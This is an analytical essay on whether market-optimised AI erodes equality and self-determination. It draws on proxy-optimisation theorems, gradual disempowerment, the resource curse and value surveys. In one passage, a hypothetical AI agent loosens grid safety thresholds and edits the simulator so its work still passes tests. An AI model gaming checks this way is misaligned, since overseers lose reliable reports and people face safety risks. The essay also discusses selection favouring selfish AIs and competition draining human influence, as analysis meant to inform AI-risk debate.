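# Would powerful AI built for profit undermine equality and self-determination?

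## What the question asks

Companies competing for profit build and sell most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence. They make money from subscriptions, advertising, and businesses that use their systems. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what this commercial pressure will do once AI is powerful, meaning able to do much of the work, persuasion and decision-making that people do now. Some think the pressure will weaken values most people share, especially equality and self-determination. Others think markets and competition are among the best protections for those values.

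People disagree partly over facts and partly because they use phrases like "AI built for profit" to mean different things.

### Three ways a market can shape an AI

Market-optimised AI is AI whose makers or owners choose its training, design or instructions for success in a market, whether they measure success by sales, subscriptions, engagement or profit. At least three arrangements fit that description.

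Developers may train a model on customers' reactions, such as rating an answer, buying the product or closing the window. They adjust the model towards whatever got the better response. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, suggests that the likely users of this method include companies that want more persuasive sales pitches, candidates who want votes and influencers who want engagement.

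"Built for profit" can also mean that a firm designs and deploys an AI to make a profit, whatever data it was trained on. The firm decides what the assistant remembers about a user, what persona it has and when it objects. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats this business model and the training method as separate reasons an assistant may fail its users. Both can contribute to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Training an AI on approval can make it flatter users even when the firm doesn't want that, and a firm whose revenue depends on engagement has a reason to leave the flattery in.

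The AI can also do the trading itself. Someone gives an agent (a system that acts over many steps instead of only answering) a budget and tells it to make money, and the agent sets prices, haggles and buys stock.

Any of these can hold without the others. A university might train a free chatbot on its users' ratings. A firm might sell subscriptions to a model trained only on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, without using customers' approval in training or telling the model to make money. A charity might take an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run) from a public laboratory and use it to run a shop. Commercial products often combine all three, which is why people treat them as the same thing. But evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others. If training on sales figures teaches a model to lie, that is a reason to worry about such training, but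 it isn't evidence against the firm that trained its model only on proofs.

### Equality and self-determination

Equality of condition is how evenly income, wealth and opportunity are spread across a population. Equality of standing means that nobody is subject to another's unchecked power, and that everyone counts equally before the law and in politics. People can have much of one and little of the other, as when a country has wide income gaps but incorruptible courts, or a barracks has equal pay but hardly any rights.

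Self-determination also has a personal and a collective form. Personal self-determination is a person's ability to form their own beliefs, values and plans and to act on them. Collective self-determination is a people's ability to decide together how to govern themselves. Giebler, Antoine and colleagues (2023), in *The "Public Attitudes towards the Liberal Script" (PALS) Survey*, derive the collective form from the personal one: individuals who may run their own lives may also form groups, and a group may then bind its members as long as each has a say. In practice the two can conflict, as when a majority votes to outlaw a minority's religion.

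These values also conflict with each other. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that hands its tax system to an AI whose only aim is to reduce economic inequality. The system collects taxes automatically, runs policy experiments on the population in real time, and adjusts the rules according to how people respond. They think such a system is feasible and could achieve equality. But it would do so by shutting out every competing political value, overriding citizens' own sense of what they owe each other, and treating people as quantities to control, which undermines the idea that they determine their own lives. Mökander and Schroeder do see one benefit, that the public can argue about the system's goal because someone has to write it down.

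The optimiser in that story belongs to a government, no market is involved, and many people would applaud its goal, but self-determination still suffers. So a case against AI built for profit has to rest on evidence that it would damage these values more than the realistic alternatives would.

### How widely people share these values

People nearly everywhere endorse equality and self-determination when asked about them in general terms. Pew Research Center's *Support for democratic principles* (2015) covered 38 countries, and majorities in all of them called religious freedom, a free press, free speech and competitive elections at least somewhat important. A median of 74% across the countries called freedom of religion very important. The medians were at least 60% for gender equality and honest elections, and at least 50% for free speech, a free press and an uncensored internet.

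People can say that free speech is important without weighing it against anything else. The Free University of Berlin's PALS survey, which reached more than 60,000 people in 30 countries between December 2021 and February 2023, asked them to choose between competing values. The study's questionnaire, *Public Attitudes towards the Liberal Script (PALS) Survey* (Giebler, Antoine and colleagues, 2023), included a six-point scale from "everyone should be allowed to live as they want" to living by society's values. Further questions asked whose opinion should decide policy when citizens disagree with elected politicians, experts, religious leaders or the military. Large companies were listed with the police and the family among the bodies that might be allowed to restrict a person's freedom. The researchers used answers like these to build an index of support for liberal principles. *Support in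 Principle, Dissatisfaction in Practice* (Giebler, 2025) reports "at least moderate support" in most of the societies and no broad support for any rival set of principles. That support for liberal principles is much weaker than in Pew's result.

People's support for equal treatment weakens further when jobs are scarce. In *Non-Discrimination in Access to the Labour Market and its Support by Citizens*, Gerhards and Giesecke (2024) used PALS questions that begin "when jobs are scarce" and propose preferring men, relatives and friends, or people of the respondent's own ethnicity or religion. Across 38,863 valid responses in 26 countries, support for hiring on qualifications alone averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was above 4 in 22 countries. Support was highest in Chile, Latvia and Sweden. Respondents in India leaned against the principle, and support in the United States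 and Britain was slightly below average, about the same as in Ghana and Tunisia.

People disagree most about remedies. Across 31 countries, Ipsos (2025) found that 43% wanted efforts to promote equality to go further and 21% wanted them rolled back, though support had slipped over two years. It also matters which kind of equality the question is about. PALS respondents chose economic inequality or hunger and poverty as major threats to their country significantly more often than gender inequality, according to *Understanding the state of liberal societies* (2024).

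People also differ on what a self-determined life requires and on which limits to it are acceptable, as Giebler notes in *Same same but different*. The PALS list of things a person might need to live freely includes practising one's religion, escaping tradition, having privacy from companies and living with low economic inequality, so two people who both value freedom could choose entirely different items from it.

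The claim that AI undermines *shared* values is therefore strongest when it concerns values most people hold, such as meaningful elections or freedom of speech and worship. It is weaker when the only complaint is that income gaps have widened, because people who agree that inequality is a threat can still disagree about how much of it to accept and what to give up to reduce it.

### What would count as undermining

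"Undermine" can mean three things of very different gravity.

People may have less equality or self-determination, for example because incomes become more unequal or because a shopping assistant steers its users towards purchases they would not have chosen on reflection. People may also stop caring about them, and no longer mind that a few firms own everything or that their opinions come from a machine. And people may lose the means to restore these values: the votes, courts, bargaining power and reliable information with which a society usually corrects its mistakes.

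People can keep holding a value even when they get less of it. Giebler found that those who endorse liberal principles most strongly tend to be the least satisfied with how their political systems work, in Chile, Germany and Sweden as well as in Russia. He suggests that many of them are dissatisfied because they think their governments do not live up to these principles. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the survey did not measure that belief.

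Giving up a value is harder to judge, because people change their minds for good reasons too. If voters come to care less about economic equality after reading and arguing about it, they have exercised self-determination. But if a system tuned to hold their attention caused the same shift without their noticing, it is fair to say the system undermined that value.

Harm to equality and self-determination is a catastrophic risk only if people lose the means to restore them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini count as catastrophic any "globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential". Twenty years of rising inequality would be bad, but people could reverse it through taxes and regulation if they still controlled their government, which they couldn't do if their votes and labour no longer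 gave them any leverage.

Some experts think concentrated power has a fairly high chance of causing a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, with each specialist rating those within their expertise. On average, they estimated an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 if institutions carry on as they are (95% interval 12% to 25%), and 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11% with precautions. One participant blamed "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse", which is close to losing the means to restore what was lost. But the survey's scale put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so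 a respondent could have had in mind a market crash, from which a society can recover. The figures therefore measure how worried these experts are about concentrated power more than how likely they think it is to be permanent.

### Serving the operator and serving society

Much of the argument relies on four economic terms. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, *Moloch's Bargain* observes that when a company's model spreads deceptive claims, the public typically bears the cost unless a court finds the company liable. A proxy is something measurable, such as profit or user ratings, that someone optimises in place of what people actually value. Exit is the ability to leave a supplier, employer or partner for another. Market discipline is the pressure that prices, customers and rivals put on a firm or an AI agent to serve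 others' interests. Much of that pressure comes from the threat of exit.

Market pressure can encourage safety spending in one part of an industry but not in another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because others get part of the benefit of its safety work without fully paying for it.

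The next distinction is about whose goals an AI serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a tool to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the tool picks up race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is polarising the country, and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system did what Mark wanted despite its effect on the country.

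Korinek and Balwit then change one detail of Mark's case, so that the polarisation dismays him. The software and the harm are the same, but the failure is now one of direct alignment, because Mark's goal was too narrow to cover what he cared about. Better engineering can help in this version but not in the one where Mark is indifferent, which is why Korinek and Balwit assign social alignment to governance, meaning norms, laws and regulators.

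They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system. A commercial assistant also has a user, whose interests may differ from the firm's. The user has some influence over the firm because they can cancel their subscription, but a bystander has no such influence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) starts from the observation that aligning individual systems with their operators' or users' intentions cannot guarantee good outcomes for society, because companies, markets and states have their own incentives, which powerful AI can amplify.

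Social alignment assumes that society has goals to align with, but the surveys show that these are patchy. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, in general, no method short of dictatorship reliably turns individual rankings into one coherent social ranking. People may still agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about B and C, and Korinek and Balwit say a socially aligned AI need only respect what people agree on. Their main example of such a shared minimum is human rights.

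### Price and value

The economist Anton Korinek had raised an early version of the whole question three years earlier. *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) contrasts market prices, which are single, unambiguous numbers, with ethical values, which are many-sided, partly unspoken, and different from person to person. Prices carry some ethical information. For example, if enough shoppers want eggs from humanely kept hens, farmers will keep hens humanely. But shoppers can only pay for what they know about, and many things that matter are never sold.

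When the two conflict, Korinek thinks economic value too often wins, partly because a number is easier to act on than a scruple. Competition also shifts business to those with the fewest scruples, a pattern he says cynical economists would call "comparative advantage in immorality". He does not think the standard theorem in defence of markets answers these concerns, because it is about the efficient use of existing resources, not the direction of invention. Later mathematical work on incomplete objectives makes the worry about one-number goals more precise.

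Applied to AI, the argument concerns both equality and self-determination. Automation can lower some workers' wages and raise owners' incomes. Systems optimized for sales or attention can exploit people's impulses at the expense of their long-term goals, which Korinek calls hacking the human brain. Ownership also confers control, so if AI earns a growing share of output, control over resources shifts from workers to the owners of AI. On this account, a large enough loss of equality of condition becomes a loss of self-determination. Korinek calls this shift in control an economic version of the AI control problem, the fear that humans will lose control over superintelligent machines, and thinks it may happen long before such machines exist.

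Korinek thinks the alternatives to an economy in which markets play a large role are unpromising, and he would correct prices through taxes, subsidies and regulation. He also points out that techniques that exploit people's impulses can serve their own plans, as fitness apps do. His paper is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute.

One side argues that powerful AI optimised for the market would erode equality and self-determination until people could no longer restore them. It reasons that money measures only part of what people value, and that firms that protect the rest lose out to competitors. The other side argues that competition, the freedom to leave and widely spread ownership force AI and its makers to serve people on terms those people accept. On this view, these pressures protect both values better than any authority put in charge of AI would.

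## The case that profit leaves out what people value

The case against market-optimised AI starts from a gap between what earns money and what people care about. It has three premises:

1. Profit counts only some of what people value.
2. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at raising whatever number people give it, trades away what the number leaves out.
3. The more capable the AI, the more it trades away.

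If these hold, and if profit leaves out equality and self-determination, then powerful AI built for profit will tend to reduce both.

Hardly anyone disputes that profit leaves out some of what people value. Korinek gives the example of a job, which provides friendships, structure, status and a sense of belonging as well as a wage. A worker who loses the job can't buy those things separately, and an employer comparing the wage with the price of a machine has no reason to count them. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the formal version of this argument starts from the idea that people care about many things and would probably forget some of them when writing an AI's objective. But a firm can also leave something out without forgetting it, for example when it knows that its product isolates people but would earn the same money either way.

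An AI could damage something merely because its objective ignores it. Time, money and attention are scarce, so the AI has a reason to take them away from what its objective ignores and use them for what it rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm's AI assistant has 100 units of effort to divide among speed (a), charm (b) and support for the user's independent judgement (c), for example by showing its reasoning and presenting the other side. The user's welfare is √a + √b + √c. Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on one of these adds less welfare than the one before. The first unit of charm adds 1, and the fiftieth adds about 0.07.

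| Situation | a | b | c | Proxy (√a + √b) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 60 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Best possible for the user | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Profit counts only speed and charm | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Customers pay half weight for c | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| The law requires at least 20 units of c | 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.6 | 17.1 |

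If profit depends only on speed and charm, the AI ends at 50 for speed, 50 for charm and 0 for the quality that profit leaves out. Profit, the proxy for the user's welfare, rises by more than half, while the welfare itself falls by about 15%.

The AI's first changes help the user, because the starting point has more of c than is ideal. Shifting about 27 units out of c, evenly into speed and charm, brings welfare to its peak of 17.3. After about 49 units the user is worse off than at the start, and the last unit adds 0.07 to the proxy while lowering the user's welfare by 0.93. A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. An AI that could shift only 25 units would therefore leave the user better off, while one that could shift all 60 would leave the user worse off.

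### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint, like the 100 units above, limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the AI a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The AI then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

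They first show that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the process would not have settled, because the AI could cut that attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes, and score higher.

Hitting the floor might do little harm, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. One is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the example make this more likely to hold. The other is that some missing attribute has a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picked and however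 the AI searches.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and the same happens if the proxy contains any other pair.

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the theorem's conditions miss what goes wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that the guarantee depends on low floors, which the world may not have, and that it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. The 100-unit example has such a limit, and the user still loses, even though the AI can't push welfare below 10 however it divides the effort.

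Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some missing attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, the first result implies that the AI will eventually leave people worse off than they started. The example meets the condition, because the best welfare available with c at zero is 14.1. But if the firm had started at 90, 5, 5, with welfare of 14.0, the same AI would have left the user slightly better off. The argument is therefore strongest where people already have a fair amount of the value in question, as citizens of a country with honest courts and elections do.

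### Where a real market may differ

Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), were unsure how well its results applied to real settings, according to the meta-review. There are at least three reasons to doubt that they apply well to markets, apart from the question of how much of what people value is left out of profit.

Firms change their targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can help. Each step makes the person better off if the designer keeps choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the AI neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can react. They add that the AI must not hinder people from changing its objective. But markets lead a firm to correct its target when sales fall, which isn't the same as when welfare falls. Neth suggests a simpler rule, to stop optimising once things get worse,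 but concedes that people may find it hard to tell when that happens. In the example, the user would struggle to notice the loss because the AI cuts the independent judgement needed to notice it.

The theorem also holds the limits on what is possible fixed, but economies grow, and AI might raise the total from 100 units to 140. The firm could then spend nothing on c and the user's welfare would still return to 16.7. This objection matters because many people expect growth on that scale from AI. But welfare recovers only because the example adds the three terms together, so enough speed and charm can replace independent judgement. If welfare were the product of the three, it would be zero whenever c was zero, however rich the user became. Which formula is closer to the truth depends on whether people can be compensated for losing control of their own lives.

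Finally, the theorem describes where the process ends but not how fast it gets there. A market might take decades to reach a bad outcome, giving customers, rivals and legislators time to intervene.

### Why a more capable AI might do worse

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes an earlier finding by Pan that more capable agents often achieve "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect this. They study fixed objectives that score an AI only on outcomes, and profit is close to such an objective.

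In one example, a utility company has an AI maintain the software for an energy grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent AI could not have done this, because it would have struggled to get any change accepted.

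The designers could forbid that trick once they saw it, but there are too many others to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable AI can safely maximise it. That is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the AI needs in case some are out of reach. For a coding agent, they suggest that identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes of information and that the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes.

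That result relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas people often generalise from similar cases. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement remains enormous. But they assume that the AI can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If it can usually reach some acceptable outcome in a group, the requirement is much smaller.

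They also prove that a poor objective can be useful if the AI's capability is limited. Even among objectives that contain very little information about what people want, at least one leaves people better off than they started, provided the AI optimises it only up to a point. In the 100-unit example, the benefit to people peaks after 27 units, but a firm that makes money from the proxy has no reason to stop there.

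### What markets price and what they don't

The main reply is that real profit depends on far more than speed and charm. Customers who value their independent judgement will pay for an assistant that supports it. If their payments give c only half its weight, the AI chooses about 44, 44, 11 and welfare returns to about 16.7, which closes about four-fifths of the gap between the bad outcome and the best one. Even a quarter weight brings welfare to 15.7. So a proxy doesn't have to match people's values exactly, but it does have to give each important value some real weight.

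A legal rule that requires at least 20 units of c gives welfare of 17.1, more than half-weight payment does. Such a rule, like the taxes and subsidies Korinek favours, requires a political decision about what the value is worth.

Consumer demand and legal liability have both made cars safer, but they have also failed to protect people. Manufacturers now advertise safety because buyers pay for it. But in the 1960s Ford, under pressure from imports, rushed the design of the Pinto and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode when another car hit it from behind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes a favourite saying of the company's president at the time, "Safety doesn't sell". A jury later held Ford liable, but by then people had burned to death.

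The reply is strongest for things a customer can buy for themselves. Nobody can buy equality of standing for themselves alone, because either everyone in a society has it or nobody does. Suppose c were instead the effort an AI firm puts into staying answerable to courts and voters. A customer who pays only for their own small share of the benefit gives that effort almost no weight. If the weight is one hundredth, the AI devotes 0.005 of its 100 units to it, which is the bad outcome again.

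Markets also weigh what people want by how much they can spend, while equality of standing requires that everyone count the same. Even if a market could sell equal standing, it would least serve people with little money, who are often the most exposed to other people's power.

People protect equality and self-determination for one another through votes, unions, taxes and donations to groups that defend civil liberties, so these values can survive even if no one buys them. But they then need political protection, so the argument becomes much more serious if AI firms can weaken politics as well.

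### Harm from AI that does what people ask

The examples so far involve a target that is narrower than what somebody wanted. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes values that erode although the AI does exactly what people asked. (Allan Dafoe uses the phrase "value erosion" for something else, a process in which competitors with bad values displace the rest, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value erosion* explains.)

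A very helpful AI can leave people unable to manage without it. As it takes over more tasks, people practise less, and if it also makes the world faster and more complicated, they have to hand over still more. An AI that spreads its user's ideas can be so persuasive that citizens lose the agreement on basic facts that they need to govern themselves. A good AI companion never requires compromise, so people may lose the patience they need for human relationships. Hendrycks adds that people who depend on such companions will resist switching them off, even if the companions become dangerous in other ways.

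This is harder to answer with the market reply, because the customer is getting what they paid for. In the 100-unit example, users who enjoy letting the assistant think for them may put no weight on c, even though they would be better off with it.

Hendrycks offers thin evidence. Two-thirds of respondents to one survey could not spell "separate". The share of Americans who saw the opposing party as a threat to the nation's well-being doubled between 1994 and 2014, and a review of 345 studies found that loneliness among young adults rose between 1976 and 2019. These trends began long before capable conversational AI existed, so they can't show that AI causes the harm, but they suggest that lonely and polarised people are a large market. Xiaoice, a Chinese service that offers a digital girlfriend, reached a valuation of over $1 billion.

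Not every such change is harmful. People stopped memorising telephone numbers, and few regret it. Someone who hands over tedious tasks to spend more time on their own projects has arguably gained self-determination. Hendrycks's argument depends on the stronger claim that people will also hand over the judgement they would need to take back the other tasks they have delegated.

### Is this just capitalism?

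*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay in the Greco Wansley newsletter, argues that AI misalignment is a special case of a problem built into capitalism. Companies in a market economy pursue what consumers will pay for, which is close to human flourishing but not the same. The essay's main example is the opioid painkiller OxyContin, whose maker, Purdue Pharma, played down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed the drug, pharmacies kept filling the prescriptions, and the consultancy McKinsey proposed paying distributors a rebate for each overdose. They all made money from the same sales, so they did not need to conspire. Regulation did not solve the problem either, since the official chiefly responsible for approving the drug later went to work for Purdue.

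A reader of the essay objected that the market had served consumers' preferences all too well, and that the real mismatch was between what people want and what is good for them. On this view, OxyContin is the same kind of problem as Hendrycks's AI companions. But Purdue also misled its customers about the drug's risk, so their choices were a poor guide even to what they wanted.

The essay still favours capitalism, despite its misalignment, over Soviet planning. Soviet planners could not work out how many replacement windscreen wipers to make, so drivers had to guard theirs against theft. Tim O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* is harsher. It borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" with an overriding command to raise profits.

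If corporations are already misaligned optimisers, their record is somewhat reassuring, because people have lived with them for centuries and kept a good deal of equality and self-determination. How reassuring it is depends on what has restrained corporations and whether AI would remove those restraints.

Employees can object to what a company does by leaking documents, refusing orders or resigning. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that they also don't all want the same things, which keeps a company from pursuing any goal single-mindedly. The opioid case shows how weak this check can be, since so many professionals went along. An AI workforce could weaken it further, particularly if thousands of agents are copies of one model. Developers could train AI to refuse harmful work, and it might then refuse more reliably than frightened employees do, but the company would often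 choose the AI that is supposed to check it.

Corporations are also slow. *Are corporations superintelligent* says they can divide a large job into human-sized pieces, which is how they design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But adding people doesn't make anyone think faster, and Arbital points out that a company can't redesign its executives. AI is much less limited in these ways, because developers can speed it up and retrain it. Its speed matters because the most promising way around the theorem works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to correct its target. Courts took years to catch up with Purdue, even though its staff worked at human speed.

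The most important limit on corporations is that they need people. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a forum post, notes that states and companies have no incentive to get rid of the humans they rely on. A firm that needs workers must pay them and has to worry that they will strike or leave. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when that need ends. In its model, AIs competing for human cooperation bid up what they offer, but the value of that cooperation falls to zero once they no longer depend on it, however many AIs there are. A company run entirely by AI would still need customers, and a state to enforce its contracts. People would keep that leverage as long as the customers were people and the state answered to them.

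## The case that competition removes the need for people

Companies and governments treat people reasonably well partly because they need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI, and that people will then lose their influence even if nobody intends it. The paper's title is now the usual name for this slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture.

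### How influence drains away

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying when they work and spend. A town has coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, which they then spend on things they want themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. They put labour's share of American GDP at around 60% for over a century and consumer spending at around 70%, so what ordinary people do and want directs most of the economy.

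States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and police officers can refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, though less directly. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become.

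Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both, and competition gives firms strong reasons to let it. A firm that makes a person approve every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. An employee needs years of training, while a firm can copy an AI for the cost of running it. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, students stop training for it and firms stop teaching it, which makes AI the only option sooner.

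People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people using AI could outcompete those working alone on speed and ability, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work could then gradually come to reflect those values less, even though a person still signs it.

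This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose that firms run by people make up 90% of an economy and grow by 3% a year, while firms run by AI make up 10% and grow by 8%. After 50 years the firms run by people have more than quadrupled in size, but their share of the economy has fallen to 46%. After 100 years their share is 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they think prosperity would make it hard to notice. In their more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, although entertainment might be nearly free.

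### Why economy, state and culture may not rescue one another

The state may not stop companies from replacing workers, because the economy, the state and culture can corrupt one another as easily as correct one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. AI companies already have an interest in weakening some regulation, and companies that invest heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites. If replacing workers makes these companies richer, they can spend more on persuading governments and the public to allow further replacement.

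A remedy for people's loss of influence in one area can also weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they want, but their political position is weaker because they now depend on the government for money, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from AI propaganda gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more power over the state avoids that danger, but it gives more influence over the state to whoever can shape voters' opinions.

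Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership, mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them. A country that adopts such rules on its own may also fall behind countries that don't.

### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the related argument that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government that lives on oil money has less need for people's taxes, so it can pay for itself without educating anyone, as long as it has enough workers to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on a larger scale, because AI doesn't run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials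 an oil state still needs.

They suggest measuring how far the curse has advanced by the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

There is good evidence that oil has this effect in dictatorships, but the evidence for democracies is mixed. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. A statistical synthesis of 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy. In countries that were already democratic, some studies find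 that oil makes governments more stable, some find no such benefit, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones with weak institutions.

There is also some direct evidence that taxation makes people hold governments to account. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more, but a "windfall" treatment did not. This supports the worry that people would be less likely to hold a state to account if it paid them instead of taxing them.

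Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed data going back to 1800 from a later version of that study and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries from 1940 to 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but it too finds substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

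Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated the contracts, and rulers got the money. So oil seems to have begun blocking democracy only once states captured the profits. If AI follows the same pattern, private ownership alone won't produce the curse, but a government that funds itself from AI might. That would fit the warning about redistribution but weaken the case for blaming the profit motive.

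Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* adds Canada and Denmark, and notes that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that Guyana's recent discovery of a great deal of oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, also find that the effect differs between countries. Drago and Laine interpret their findings as showing that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not.

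Oil states also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Each country had a single autocratic ruler for most of that time. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Omanis got hospitals but very little collective self-determination, so a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them without letting them govern.

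None of these countries fully tests the argument about AI. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so Norway can't show that a democracy would survive if its people did none of those things. The oil dictatorships still need soldiers, so the danger from AI may be greater than their example suggests. Drago and Laine discuss research that attributes the Gulf monarchies' welfare spending to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove much of that fear.

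### Which AIs and which societies survive

Competition also determines which AI systems become common. Copies of an AI spread when it earns enough to pay for more computing power, whether or not it is good for people. Hendrycks argues that this kind of natural selection would favour selfish AIs.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe such a process approvingly. They propose a new kind of company, which people own and AIs run. Badly managed ones would run out of money and computing power and shut down. They expect the survivors to have stable goals and something to lose, so courts could influence them with fines. That may be right, but the same process rewards firms for serving people only while doing so brings in resources. Today it does, because people are the customers. If AI-run firms mostly bought from and sold to one another, a firm could prosper while ignoring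 people.

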